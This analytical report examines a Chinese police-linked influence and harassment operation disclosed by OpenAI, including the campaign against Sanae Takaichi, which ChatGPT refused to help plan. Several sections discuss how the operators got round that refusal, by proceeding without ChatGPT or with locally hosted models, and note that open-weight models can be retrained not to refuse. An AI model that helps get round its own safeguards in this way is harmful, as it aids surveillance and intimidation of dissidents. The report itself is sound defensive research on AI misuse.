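In another case, the user claimed that plain-clothes officers had actually put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic. OpenAI doesn't explain "authentic", but it presumably means that the posters appeared to be the work of angry local people.

That would explain the plain clothes, since a neighbor who saw uniformed officers putting up the posters would have known who was behind them. The posters could embarrass the family and make neighbors wary of them, and the photographs could persuade strangers online that the critic's own community had turned against them. The critic would also learn that somebody hostile had stood outside their relatives' homes. This could be especially distressing if the critic lived abroad and could not go to help, although OpenAI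 doesn't say where this one lived.

The photographs would also be difficult to debunk because, unlike a fake screenshot of a post that never existed, they would show real posters on a real street. Only the posters' apparent author would be false, so anyone checking the pictures for signs of editing or AI generation would find nothing wrong.

Because the last step took place online, an investigator who knew the critic's name might still find the pictures. OpenAI did not report finding any. Such pictures would show only that someone had put up posters. Identifying the police would take a witness, security camera footage or an internal record. The family may know more, but they live within reach of the officers they would accuse.

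### Pressure on relatives

Journalists who investigate this pressure have the same problem. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that targets wanted to tell their stories but feared the authorities would threaten or jail their families in China and Hong Kong. So ICIJ kept many of them anonymous in *China Targets*, an investigation it published with 42 media partners in 2025, and asked for evidence to support their accounts. They supplied secret recordings of police interrogations, messages from security officers and screenshots of warnings about hacking attempts.

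ICIJ identified tactics including surveillance, threats, online smear campaigns, and the repeated interrogation and detention of relatives. These include both the online and offline methods the user described. ICIJ's evidence is better than the user's reports because it comes from the targets and reporters checked it against documents. It doesn't show the coordination the user claimed, because it doesn't establish whether the officers who questioned a target's parents knew about the online smears.

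Chinese authorities also use relatives to make people return to China. Goto and Seto cite three methods of "involuntary return" identified by Safeguard Defenders: using family members in China as hostages, threatening or harassing the target directly or through others, and kidnapping the target abroad. Most of the user's operations aimed instead to silence critics wherever they lived, but an officer who has already found a target's relatives could use them for either purpose.

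American courts have tested some of this evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that a federal jury had convicted three defendants over the stalking of US residents whom China wanted back. Two had knowingly acted at the direction of Chinese officials as part of a repatriation campaign called "Operation Fox Hunt". The third had left a threatening note at the victims' home. Like the posters in the user's account, such a note shows targets that someone hostile knows where they live.

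Dissidents can also cooperate because of their relatives. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US* that Yuanjun Tang, a veteran of the 1989 Tiananmen protests living in New York, informed on fellow activists. His lawyer said Tang had desperately wanted to visit his ailing parents and brother, and had accepted help from a man he did not know was a spy. His mother and brother had died by the time he reached China.

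According to prosecutors, Tang gave Chinese authorities information about dozens of people between 2018 and 2023, and let a handler into a 140-member online chat group he had started. The authorities could use such access to learn which families to visit. At Tang's sentencing in November 2026, several activists said they believed the deaths of relatives in China were suspicious, and one described being stabbed in the throat. The judge said claims that Tang's actions had caused harm could not be proven, and gave him three years' probation rather than the five years in prison prosecutors wanted.

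Even with Tang's guilty plea, prosecutors could not establish what had happened to people in China as a result of Tang's actions. It is therefore unsurprising that OpenAI could not check the user's offline cases, and this is little reason to think they are false.

### Posing as American officials

By the user's account, operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn an apparently US-based dissident that their public statements were illegal. The operators may have chosen this disguise because US immigration officials can arrest people in the United States, which Chinese police cannot lawfully do.

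Impersonating immigration officials would be effective because they can detain and deport people, and for a Chinese exile deportation may mean being handed to the police they fled. Criticizing a foreign government is legal in the United States, so the warning was probably false, but someone waiting for an asylum decision might not want to risk ignoring it. The fear would also have some basis. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) lists Guan Heng, who had filmed detention centers in Xinjiang, among the exiled activists whom real US authorities detained in 2025.

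OpenAI's word "disguised" suggests a visit in person, but its description would also fit a video call. Someone in an office in China could make such a call at almost no risk, whereas a visit would require a person in the United States who could pass for an American official and was willing to risk prison.

The user described one occasion of impersonating US immigration officials. Lyngaas begins his CNN article by describing a sprawling operation focused on intimidating dissidents abroad, "including by impersonating US immigration officials", which a reader could easily take to mean a regular practice.

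### Overseas police stations

If the impostors did visit in person, the Chinese police would have needed help in the United States. They have had such help before. Safeguard Defenders exposed their overseas "service stations" in September 2022 and raised its count to 102 stations in 53 countries that December. Its evidence included public information from China, where the authorities had advertised the stations.

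Goto and Seto explain that associations of overseas Chinese, not police officers, usually run the stations. Officially, they help people with tasks such as renewing a Chinese driver's license. Even that breaks the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations if the host country has not agreed to it, but it is very different from harassing dissidents. The figure of 102 is a count of reported stations, and there is no public evidence that all of them took part in political repression. Using volunteers gives the ministry some protection, because it can disown them more easily than officers.

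The best-documented station was in an office building in Manhattan's Chinatown. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bronx Man Convicted of Operating Police Station for the Chinese Government*, Lu Jianwang, a US citizen, and Chen Jinping began working with others to set it up in January 2022, on the orders of an official of the Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors said Lu had attended a ceremony in Fujian province where the ministry announced 30 such stations worldwide (Newsday, 2026). The FBI searched the office that October and found a banner reading "Fuzhou Police Overseas Service Station, New York, USA". Agents also found that the two men had deleted their WeChat messages with their handler at the ministry.

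Chen pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to act as a Chinese agent. On 13 May 2026, after a one-week trial, a Brooklyn jury convicted Lu of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government and of obstruction of justice, but acquitted him of a related conspiracy charge (Associated Press, 2026). Goto and Seto state in a footnote that Lu was acquitted and Chen found guilty, but they wrote in April 2025, before Lu's trial. Bloomberg Law's *Man Accused of Running China Police Outpost in NY Convicted* (2026) reported that neither man had been sentenced at the time of the verdict and that Lu's lawyer planned to challenge it.

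The charges concerned Lu's work for a foreign government and the deleted messages, so the jury did not have to decide whether he had harassed anyone. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had turned a well-meaning community leader's bureaucratic misstep into a crime. Prosecutors said the deleted messages included orders to silence and intimidate dissidents. The Justice Department says Lu's handler asked him to locate a pro-democracy advocate who had moved to the United States.

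Someone would have to locate a dissident before knocking on the door dressed as an immigration official. The case makes the user's claim more plausible because it shows that the ministry could recruit people in the United States to do such work. But there is no known link between the Manhattan station and the impostors, and OpenAI did not say whether the user worked in Fujian.

### Counting transnational repression

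The most widely used count of transnational repression comes from Freedom House, an American human-rights organization. Its *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* reports 1,375 incidents by at least 54 governments between 2014 and 2025. China ranks first, and New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*, a repost of an ICIJ article, puts its share at 319 incidents, or about 23 percent.

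That article says the total for China "rose to 319" in 2025. This is the running total since 2014, rather than the count for 2025 alone. Freedom House recorded 126 new incidents by all governments that year. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China. If Freedom House counted each man separately, that operation accounted for almost a third of the year's incidents, so a sharp yearly rise does not necessarily mean that Chinese police became more active everywhere.

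Freedom House compiles its database from news stories, reports by civil society groups and international organizations, and other public sources, and believes the database captures only a small fraction of cases. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* describes the incidents as alleged, which is sensible because the database includes incidents without requiring a court verdict.

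The database covers only direct, physical incidents, such as assaults, kidnappings, detentions and deportations. A fake obituary or posters outside a family's home in China would not count. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan explain that immigration detention usually counts only if it ends in deportation or if there is evidence that a foreign government was behind it. The database therefore leaves out most of what the user described, and the figure of 319 cannot be used to estimate the size of "cyber special operations".

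ICIJ counted people rather than incidents. Its reporters and their partners heard from 105 people in 23 countries, including political dissidents from mainland China and Hong Kong, Uyghurs, Tibetans and practitioners of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. Its data team drew up a list of the main tactics from early interviews and confidential Chinese government records, then compared each person's account with the list and checked the documents they had provided. ICIJ's count includes online smears and pressure on families, which Freedom House's excludes. But the reporters sought out people whom China had targeted, so the figure does not measure how common such treatment is among Chinese people abroad. It also cannot be added to Freedom House's 319 incidents, because the two counts use different units and may cover some of the same people.

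Both methods are likely to miss people whom the pressure has silenced completely, because someone who stops speaking in public after the police visit their parents has little reason to describe the visit to a journalist. CIVICUS Lens' *Democratic states have been slow to recognise Chinese transnational repression* reports that many activists abroad have given up their advocacy for fear that the authorities would harm or imprison their families.

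## How an operation is planned, run and reported: the campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI learned about most of the operations only from accounts the user wrote afterwards. But the user asked for help with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi before it began, so it is possible to compare the plan with the later status report, and both with what appeared online.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
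| 1 October | A conference in Tokyo receives Takaichi's message on Inner Mongolia |
| 9 October | A second conference receives the same message |
| Mid-October | The user asks ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Takaichi, and ChatGPT refuses |
| 21 October | Takaichi becomes prime minister |
| 27 October | A new YouTube channel posts a video attacking Takaichi, and a Pixiv account posts its cartoons |
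| End of October | The user asks ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign |
| 7 November | Takaichi suggests that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan |
| 18 November | The YouTube channel posts the video again with a more idiomatic hashtag |
| 19 November | An X account that had insulted Li Ying ("Teacher Li") in January posts the original hashtag |

### A message on China's National Day

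The conference on 1 October marked the centenary of the Inner Mongolian People's Party, and its organizers deliberately chose China's National Day. Takaichi led a group of Japanese lawmakers who support ethnic Mongolians in China. Her message expressed "deep indignation" that the Chinese Communist Party was still oppressing them, according to a translation by SMHRIC (2025), a human-rights group in New York. The message carried more weight when the second conference received it on 9 October, because Japan's governing party had just elected Takaichi its leader. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that using human rights to vilify China was "doomed to fail".

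OpenAI says only that the user made the request after Takaichi publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. This message is most likely the criticism OpenAI means, since the request came within days of the second conference.

The user gave ChatGPT six elements and asked for help turning them into a plan. The first was to post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them. The second was to criticize her position on immigration, partly by using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents. The third focused on the cost of living and would use both fake social media accounts and co-opted local internet users. The fourth was to accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings. The fifth was to stir up anger about US tariffs, so that relations with America would distract people from relations with China. Only the sixth dealt with the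 original complaint, by spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

Most of the plan therefore had nothing to do with what Takaichi had said. Prices, immigration and tariffs were already contentious in Japan, so the operators would not have had to persuade anyone that these issues mattered. But some of the ideas look poorly thought out. Complaints from foreigners about a politician who wants stricter immigration rules could easily make her more popular with voters who want the same.

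ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while.

### The report at the end of the month

About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report with five main topics: negative comments, immigration, living conditions, far-right links and tariffs. The topics match the first five elements of the plan so closely that OpenAI had no doubt the report was about the same campaign.

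The report did not mention Inner Mongolia. Perhaps the operators realized that praising conditions there would draw attention to a subject most Japanese voters knew little about. Convincing posts about Inner Mongolia may also have been harder to produce than complaints about prices. The subject still came up after Takaichi met Xi Jinping on 31 October, when someone asked her whether they had discussed human rights in the region, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae regarding the Japan-China Summit Meeting*.

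The user also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI doesn't name the influencers or say whether any agreed, and requests count as activity in a work report even if everyone ignores them.

Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* says Chinese law enforcement reportedly flooded political offices with emails from fake foreign nationals. The emails were a suggestion in the October plan, and OpenAI did not report that anyone had sent them. The article also mentions thousands of accounts, but that was the user's total for all the operations, not for the campaign against Takaichi alone.

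The plan, the report and the posts suggest that an operation follows a cycle. A foreign politician says something objectionable, and someone drafts a list of themes. Operators prepare accounts, launch hashtags and post memes. Someone then reports the results to superiors, and the operators adjust their material and continue. In this case, less than four weeks passed between Takaichi's message on 1 October and the posts on 27 October.

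OpenAI did not say who chose Takaichi as a target, who approved the plan or whether the user had any authority over the operators. The user may have been a manager or just the person who wrote up the work. At least one of the user's other reports was monthly, which suggests some regular reporting, but one campaign is not enough evidence that every operation went through the same steps.

### How OpenAI matched the posts

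The rare hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" led OpenAI to posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, and other features of those posts strengthened the match.

Many of the accounts were created in late October. Ordinary users of a political hashtag have accounts of all ages, so a cluster of new accounts suggests that someone created them for the campaign. One Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October, the day the YouTube channel appeared.

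The accounts also shared memes that fit the plan. In one meme on Blogspot, they used a doctored photograph to claim that Takaichi had secretly met the leader of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group. In another, they complained about American beef taking over half of Japan's market. The second meme was aimed at Japanese readers but had a Chinese title, which suggests that the person posting it worked in Chinese and forgot to translate the title.

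The timing is also evidence that the user was involved in the campaign, because the user listed its themes about two weeks before the posts appeared. The themes alone would be weak evidence, since Takaichi's opponents in Japan also called her far-right and plenty of people disliked the tariffs. Someone who had only noticed the campaign online could have copied its hashtag into a report, but could not have sent OpenAI an outline of it in advance.

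In November, OpenAI found accounts using a second hashtag with the same meaning but in more natural Japanese. They posted the same memes and English-language criticism of Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. The best evidence linking the two hashtags came from the YouTube channel, which posted versions of one video three times: on 27 October under the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes", on 6 November with the original hashtag, and on 18 November with the new one. Someone apparently noticed that the original hashtag sounded wrong, but took about three weeks to correct it.

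The X account that connects this campaign with the attacks on Li missed the correction. It used the original hashtag on 19 November, a day after the YouTube channel switched to the new one. The account had not posted since insulting Li in January. One of its new tweets called Takaichi "one of the most dangerous women in the world" and accused her of threatening war over Taiwan.

The simplest explanation is that an office kept the account in reserve and used it again when it had a new target. The owner could instead have sold the account or lost it to a hacker between January and November. The account is less likely to belong to an ordinary nationalist who dislikes both Li and Takaichi, because that person would have had to come across a hashtag that hardly anyone was using. The account makes it likely that the same operator ran both campaigns, but it doesn't show who employed that operator.

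### Four views on YouTube

Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. By 28 November, none of the three versions of the video had more than four views, and some of those views may have come from the operators checking their own work. The most viewed Pixiv meme had 108.

Some of the deleted posts may have done better than the surviving ones. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI found only a handful of uses of the hashtags. But accounts that lasted only a few days would have had little time to attract followers, so they are unlikely to have had a large audience.

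A Russian case in the same report suggests why the numbers were so low. A user connected with the Rybar network had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, six of which appeared on different X accounts. One tweet received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than AI's role in writing the text. The operators attacking Takaichi used accounts that were mostly only days or weeks old, so better memes would probably not have helped them much.

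### What Japan's government and outside researchers found

The Japanese government took the matter seriously despite the low viewing figures. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said at a Friday briefing that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy", the Washington Examiner reported. A spokesperson for Takaichi told Reuters that her office knew of suspicious foreign accounts posting about Japan's elections, and called for urgent countermeasures. Neither statement included new evidence about the October campaign.

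Maria Riofrio, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute, studied a later set of attacks. Around the time of Takaichi's easy election victory in February 2026, 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels portrayed her as corrupt, militaristic and backed by a cult. They belonged to a network of at least 327 accounts, nearly half of which attacked Donald Trump. Riofrio thinks the network is probably part of Spamouflage. One tweet accusing Takaichi of belonging to a cult received two likes but more than 1,000 views, over nine times as many as the most-viewed Pixiv meme in October. That is still a tiny audience for a national election.

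The institute's mission is to strengthen US national security against hostile powers, and the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the institute's analysis "groundless". However, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that the same operation, which Google calls Dragonbridge, had become notably more assertive in the Asia-Pacific and had targeted Japan's political leadership. Google can examine accounts on its own services, so its statement is useful support. Neither Riofrio nor Google said that Chinese police were responsible.

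The Yomiuri Shimbun and Sakana AI studied a much larger body of posts than OpenAI did. Sakana AI's *Mapping State-Sponsored Narratives* (2026) explains that its system identifies narratives by reading posts in context instead of searching for keywords. Such a system can detect a large campaign even if its posts have no phrase in common, but it can't connect them to a particular office. OpenAI searched for one odd hashtag and found very few posts, which it connected to a document.

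The two studies also differ on timing. The Yomiuri analysis took the six-day delay after Takaichi's Taiwan remark as a sign that Beijing was watching Japan's response before deciding what to do. Asia Business Daily reported that a Japanese official found this plausible but called Chinese decision-making a "black box". The campaign that the ChatGPT user described was already running 11 days before the remark.

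Sinopsis' *China’s “Special Cognitive Warfare Operation” Against Japan and Its Trajectory* argues that Beijing had prepared its campaign in advance and used the Taiwan remark as a pretext. The October plan gives this limited support, because it shows that someone apparently connected with the police was already trying to discredit Takaichi. But that plan responded to a different grievance, and its posts were too few to look like the opening of a national campaign. It seems more likely that a small operation was already under way and added Taiwan to its material when the subject became important.

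### Where AI came in

The best-documented use of AI in the campaign is for paperwork. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but OpenAI mentions no refusal when the user returned with the report. OpenAI also says the posts it found did not appear to come from its models. It is well placed to check this because it can compare public posts with text and images its systems have produced.

It is much less clear which other models, if any, the operators used. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the campaign had probably gone ahead with locally hosted Chinese models. CyberScoop thought the group had likely prepared the campaign with a different model. OpenAI's written report is more cautious and says only that the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. The operators could have used another model, or written the plan themselves,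 since they already had the six elements.

The posts contain some direct evidence of AI use, since four of the Pixiv account's five cartoons were labeled as AI-generated. The labels don't identify the model, and dozens of freely available tools can draw a cartoon.

The user described systematic use of AI across the operations for monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal documents. OpenAI directly observed only the last of these, so the other four rest on the user's account. A language model can sort thousands of posts to find those critical of the Party, summarize what one critic has written over several years, translate the summary for an officer who doesn't read English, draft replies and then help write the monthly report. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told CNN that US-China competition in AI extends to the "daily planning and execution of surveillance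 and information efforts", according to Taiwan News.

### DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8

In one monthly report, the user named three models that teams in their province had experimented with. OpenAI could not confirm this, and "experimented" could mean anything from a brief test to a working system.

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons through a problem step by step in writing before answering. It could help with tasks such as planning a campaign or using scattered clues to identify who runs an anonymous account. Qwen2.5 is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can translate, summarize and write short comments in bulk. The models come in many sizes, and the smallest run on an ordinary computer.

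YOLOv8, by contrast, finds objects such as people or vehicles in photographs and video and draws a labeled box around each one. With extra training, it could pick out a particular flag or banner, which would help in sorting pictures of protests. It can't identify individuals without other software. Its developer, Ultralytics, is based outside China, which fits OpenAI's remark that the models were mostly but not exclusively Chinese. Police often analyze video for ordinary purposes, so the user's monthly report may have covered some AI work unrelated to harassing dissidents.

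None of these three models generates pictures, so the operators can't have used them to make the Pixiv cartoons. If they used another model on their own machines, OpenAI did not name it.

Teams running these models on their own machines would not have to send information about targets to another company, and no developer could cut them off by closing their accounts.

### Surveillance tools in OpenAI's 2025 cases

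OpenAI had already found people in China who combined ChatGPT with models running elsewhere. Its *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), published that February, describes a group of accounts used to write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The tool was supposed to collect posts and comments from sites including X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, look for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human-rights protests, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The operators had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

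One of the accounts also asked ChatGPT to correct code that appeared to run the tool. The model named most often in the code was a small version of Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, which the operator ran through Ollama, a free program for running models locally. The account also mentioned Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models and could not tell whether anyone had ever used the tool.

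This case makes the February 2026 user's claims about local models more believable because it includes actual code. It also shows that the dependence on Chinese models is only partial. An American open-weight model can do the same work, and Meta would know as little about how its model was being used as Alibaba would about its own.

The cases from October 2025 had closer links to government. One user, who said they had a government client, wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, who OpenAI thought was likely connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people in an undefined "high-risk"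 category were traveling.

Other users asked ChatGPT about particular people. One asked who was funding an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. In both cases, ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answer.

These requests resemble the first stage of the campaigns that the February 2026 user described, in which operators identify a critic and decide whom to pursue. But they don't show that a single system exists. There is no known link between the users, and OpenAI described its October cases as a limited snapshot of individuals using ChatGPT, not evidence of adoption by whole institutions. Most of the users were also selling or proposing something, and a proposal for a tool that tracks Uyghur travelers doesn't establish that the tool exists.

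The operators behind the campaign that OpenAI called "Sneer Review" in June 2025 divided the work differently, using ChatGPT to write their posts as well as their performance reviews. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that they used it to generate critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met with widespread backlash. Some Chinese operators therefore do use American models for their public posts. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that two more groups had done so, and said it could not determine why they had chosen ChatGPT.

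### More recent cases from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has since reported similar misuse. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that the surveillance cases came from China, Iran and West Africa, and that Anthropic warned that governments were increasingly using AI to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

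A single consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to create a system that gathers data from mobile phone operators and builds dossiers on people, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). This goes well beyond the proposals and sales pitches in OpenAI's 2025 cases. If one person with a capable model can build what used to require a team, staff numbers may become a poorer guide to what a security service can do. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what is typical.

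Operators outside China also ask chatbots to help with work reports, a habit that may have spread or may always have been common. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation, with a section on internal reporting for each. Huo notes that the Russian updates gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Internal paperwork may be the most useful thing an AI company sees, because operators use it to claim credit with their bosses for posts designed to hide who is responsible.

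### What did the refusal achieve?

The refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. Within about two weeks, posts appeared on most of the themes the user had listed. The user's own report suggests that the platforms hindered the operation more than the refusal did, by removing so many of its accounts.

ChatGPT's refusal could have achieved little in this case because the user needed little help. Someone who already has six themes can write a plan without AI or with any competent language model, and anyone running an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse. The refusal may have lowered the quality of the operators' work. With a good model's help, they would probably have learned that their Japanese hashtag sounded unnatural, but there is no evidence that they asked ChatGPT about it.

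Refusals should matter more for difficult tasks, where the freely available models are noticeably worse. Building a reliable system to monitor thousands of people is harder than writing insults about a politician. When one of the groups in the June 2026 report asked for such a system, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. The distinction between storing and collecting is hard to apply, because a surveillance system needs both.

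If ChatGPT had also refused to edit the status reports, or if OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the first refusal, the user might have moved everything to a local model. OpenAI would then have had a plan but no hashtag to search for, and could not have connected the plan to any posts. But an AI company that lets a suspicious user continue in order to learn more is also helping that user. OpenAI did not say whether it was already watching the account in October or discovered the exchange later.

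This one case does not show that refusals are useless. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead when the user came back and reported on it. A user who gave up after a refusal would have had no campaign to report, so would be much less likely to appear in a case study.

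## Why Nimmo called it industrialized, and whether the evidence bears it out

Hardly anyone saw the campaign against Takaichi, but Ben Nimmo of OpenAI described the wider effort to reporters in strong terms. "It's not just digital. It's not just about trolling. It's industrialized," he said, as quoted by Lyngaas. He added that the aim was to hit the Party's critics with "everything, everywhere, all at once".

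Nimmo doesn't seem to have explained "industrialized" in any published interview, and the word does not appear in OpenAI's written report. He came closest to defining it at the same briefing, where, according to Axios, he called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". In June 2025, he had told reporters that China was running "a growing range of covert operations using a growing range of tactics", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. He was describing the variety of the operations there, whereas "industrialized" describes how people organize the work.

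In OpenAI's newsletter on the case, Nimmo's colleague Sasha Baker called the system "bureaucratized" rather than "industrialized". A bureaucracy can run for years on paperwork without making anything that works, which an industry usually can't do, but much of the evidence fits either word.

### Six parts of the claim

In ordinary usage, an industrialized operation has staff who do the work as their job, divide it among themselves, repeat the same methods, produce a lot and report on what they produced. Nimmo's "everything, everywhere, all at once" adds a sixth feature, pressure on the same person from several directions. The evidence is stronger for some of these six than for others.

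| Part of the claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | The user's 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere | Claimed; the national total is inferred |
| Division of labor | The user's references to profiling, posting, work with influencers and censoring comments | Tasks claimed; separate teams would be a further inference |
| Repeatable methods | Accounts impersonating Hui Bo, Li Ying and Cai Xia | Matched, but police authorship is inferred |
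| Volume | Thousands of accounts and millions of posts | Claimed; only a tiny fraction matched |
| Routine reporting | Periodic status reports, at least one of them monthly | Seen directly by OpenAI |
| Several channels against one target | Lookalikes of Hui on two platforms; hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives | Online channels matched; offline ones claimed |

Routine reporting has the best support because the documents themselves are evidence of it. Even if every figure in a status report were exaggerated, the report's existence would still suggest that somebody expected one.

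But quotas and routine reporting are not signs of unusual power, since a campaign can have both without a police ministry behind it. In the same February publication, OpenAI described a campaign in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. Part of the activity came from Pakistan and involved an operator for hire.

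Division of labor has the weakest support. The user's reports mentioned many tasks, but one officer could do all of them on different days. OpenAI had much better evidence of specialization in another of its February cases, a romance scam run from Cambodia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the victims, and a "mentor" later pressed them for money. The scammers tracked the performance of departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team", and their status reports listed each victim, the staff assigned and the amount they hoped to take. OpenAI has published nothing so specific about the Chinese police.

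In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of accounts that provide more direct evidence of mass production. The operators of the data center campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. The "Tech and Tariffs" group often ordered comments in bulk, specifying how many it wanted and how short they should be. OpenAI saw these requests itself, so this evidence doesn't depend on operators' claims about their own work. However, the first group probably worked for a private company, and the second group's employer is unknown. The requests therefore show that some Chinese influence work is partly automated, but not that the police automate theirs.

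Nimmo's sixth element goes furthest beyond the matched evidence. Everything OpenAI found about Hui was online, and OpenAI named nobody when it described the user's cases that combined online harassment with offline police action. There is independent evidence that someone insulted Li on X and that police in China questioned Li's followers, but no one has shown that a single office arranged both. Even for Hui, "all at once" is unproven, because the Bluesky accounts in Hui's name date from December 2024 and OpenAI didn't say when the complaints to X supposedly began.

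A case from Italy comes closer. Impiombato and Chang (2026), in *China's transnational interference threatens digital rights globally*, report that online and offline harassment of a prominent Chinese dissident and social media activist there prompted Italy to deport eight Chinese nationals. They don't name the dissident. The description fits Li, who lives in Milan, but could fit someone else. The deportations alone also don't show that the eight worked for the police.

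If the user's reports are broadly honest, "industrialized" is a fair description of the work in one province, given the number of staff, the volume of posts and the regular paperwork. Applying it to Chinese law enforcement as a whole also assumes that the other provinces' teams are similar.

### Baker's case for counting capacity

Baker argued that anyone who still measures Chinese influence operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". In OpenAI's newsletter, Baker described the operations as a standing, routine function of the security services rather than a one-off troll campaign. If a standing unit's memes about Takaichi attract no readers, its operators keep their jobs and can move on to another target. The X account that insulted Li in January 2025 and attacked Takaichi in November may be a small example of this shift between targets.

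Baker also argued that much of the work was "the weaponization of platform governance" rather than persuasion in the traditional sense. Operators provoke a dissident into an angry reply and then report the reply in bulk, trying to turn the social media company's rules, complaint systems and automated content checks against its users.

This is a good reason to distrust view counts. A false complaint succeeds if a moderator or a piece of software accepts it, so an operation with no audience could in principle get an account with a large one removed. But this shows only that complaints could work, not that they did. Why X restricted Hui remains unknown, and the operators who forged US court papers apparently never finished the attempt.

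Capacity also has a weakness as a measure, because it counts the resources a province puts into an operation, such as a headcount of 300, and reveals very little about what they achieve. An inefficient unit can even look more formidable than an efficient one, since it needs more people and accounts to get the same result.

Baker's description of the system as "maturing" is harder to support, because showing a trend requires at least two comparable observations. US prosecutors described a command post in Beijing up to 2022, while the user described a province in 2025, and nobody knows how many operators that province had in 2022.

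Neither side's case would meet a stricter standard. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that the only rigorous test of influence is whether people behaved differently than they would have without it. Platform metrics are useful only as steps toward that comparison, and the same must be true of staff numbers.

### The Breakout Scale

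Nimmo had already created a widely used scale for rating influence operations, the Breakout Scale, while he was director of investigations at Graphika. The Brookings Institution published it in 2020. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use it to assess impact without having to measure how the targeted people's behavior changed. They look at whether material stays on one platform or moves to others, including traditional media and policy debates, and whether it stays in one community or spreads through many.

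The scale has six categories. The examples below are operations that OpenAI rated in its own reports. For one of them, "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated only "the public-facing part".

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms, but few real people pick it up | "Vague Focus" (low end) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Russian network Rybar (top end) |
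| 4 | Mainstream media | The Rudnev campaign (low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it | None of these cases |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | None of these cases |

In February 2026, OpenAI rated the other three covert influence operations in its report but did not rate the "cyber special operations" or explain why. Perhaps it thought a single rating would make little sense for so many operations, some of them partly offline. On its own, the campaign against Takaichi would probably belong in Category 2, because the posts appeared on several platforms and almost nobody shared them.

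That would put it two categories below the campaign for Rudnev, whose Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers and fewer than ten engagements per post. The Rudnev campaign reached Category 4 because regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. A Russian operation in Africa received the same rating for placing articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed academic for whom OpenAI could find no credible evidence. These ratings are a reasonable measure of how far an operation's material traveled, but they don't measure how many people it employs or whom it frightens.

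The scale is a poor guide to intimidation because a threat needs only one recipient. The terrorist images that operators supposedly sent to the owner of @xu96175836 would rank at the bottom of the scale even if the owner had never posted again. A lie told to a suspect's landlord would not rank at all because it involves no platform. A successful threat may make an operation look less important, because a target who falls silent gives other people less to share and discuss.

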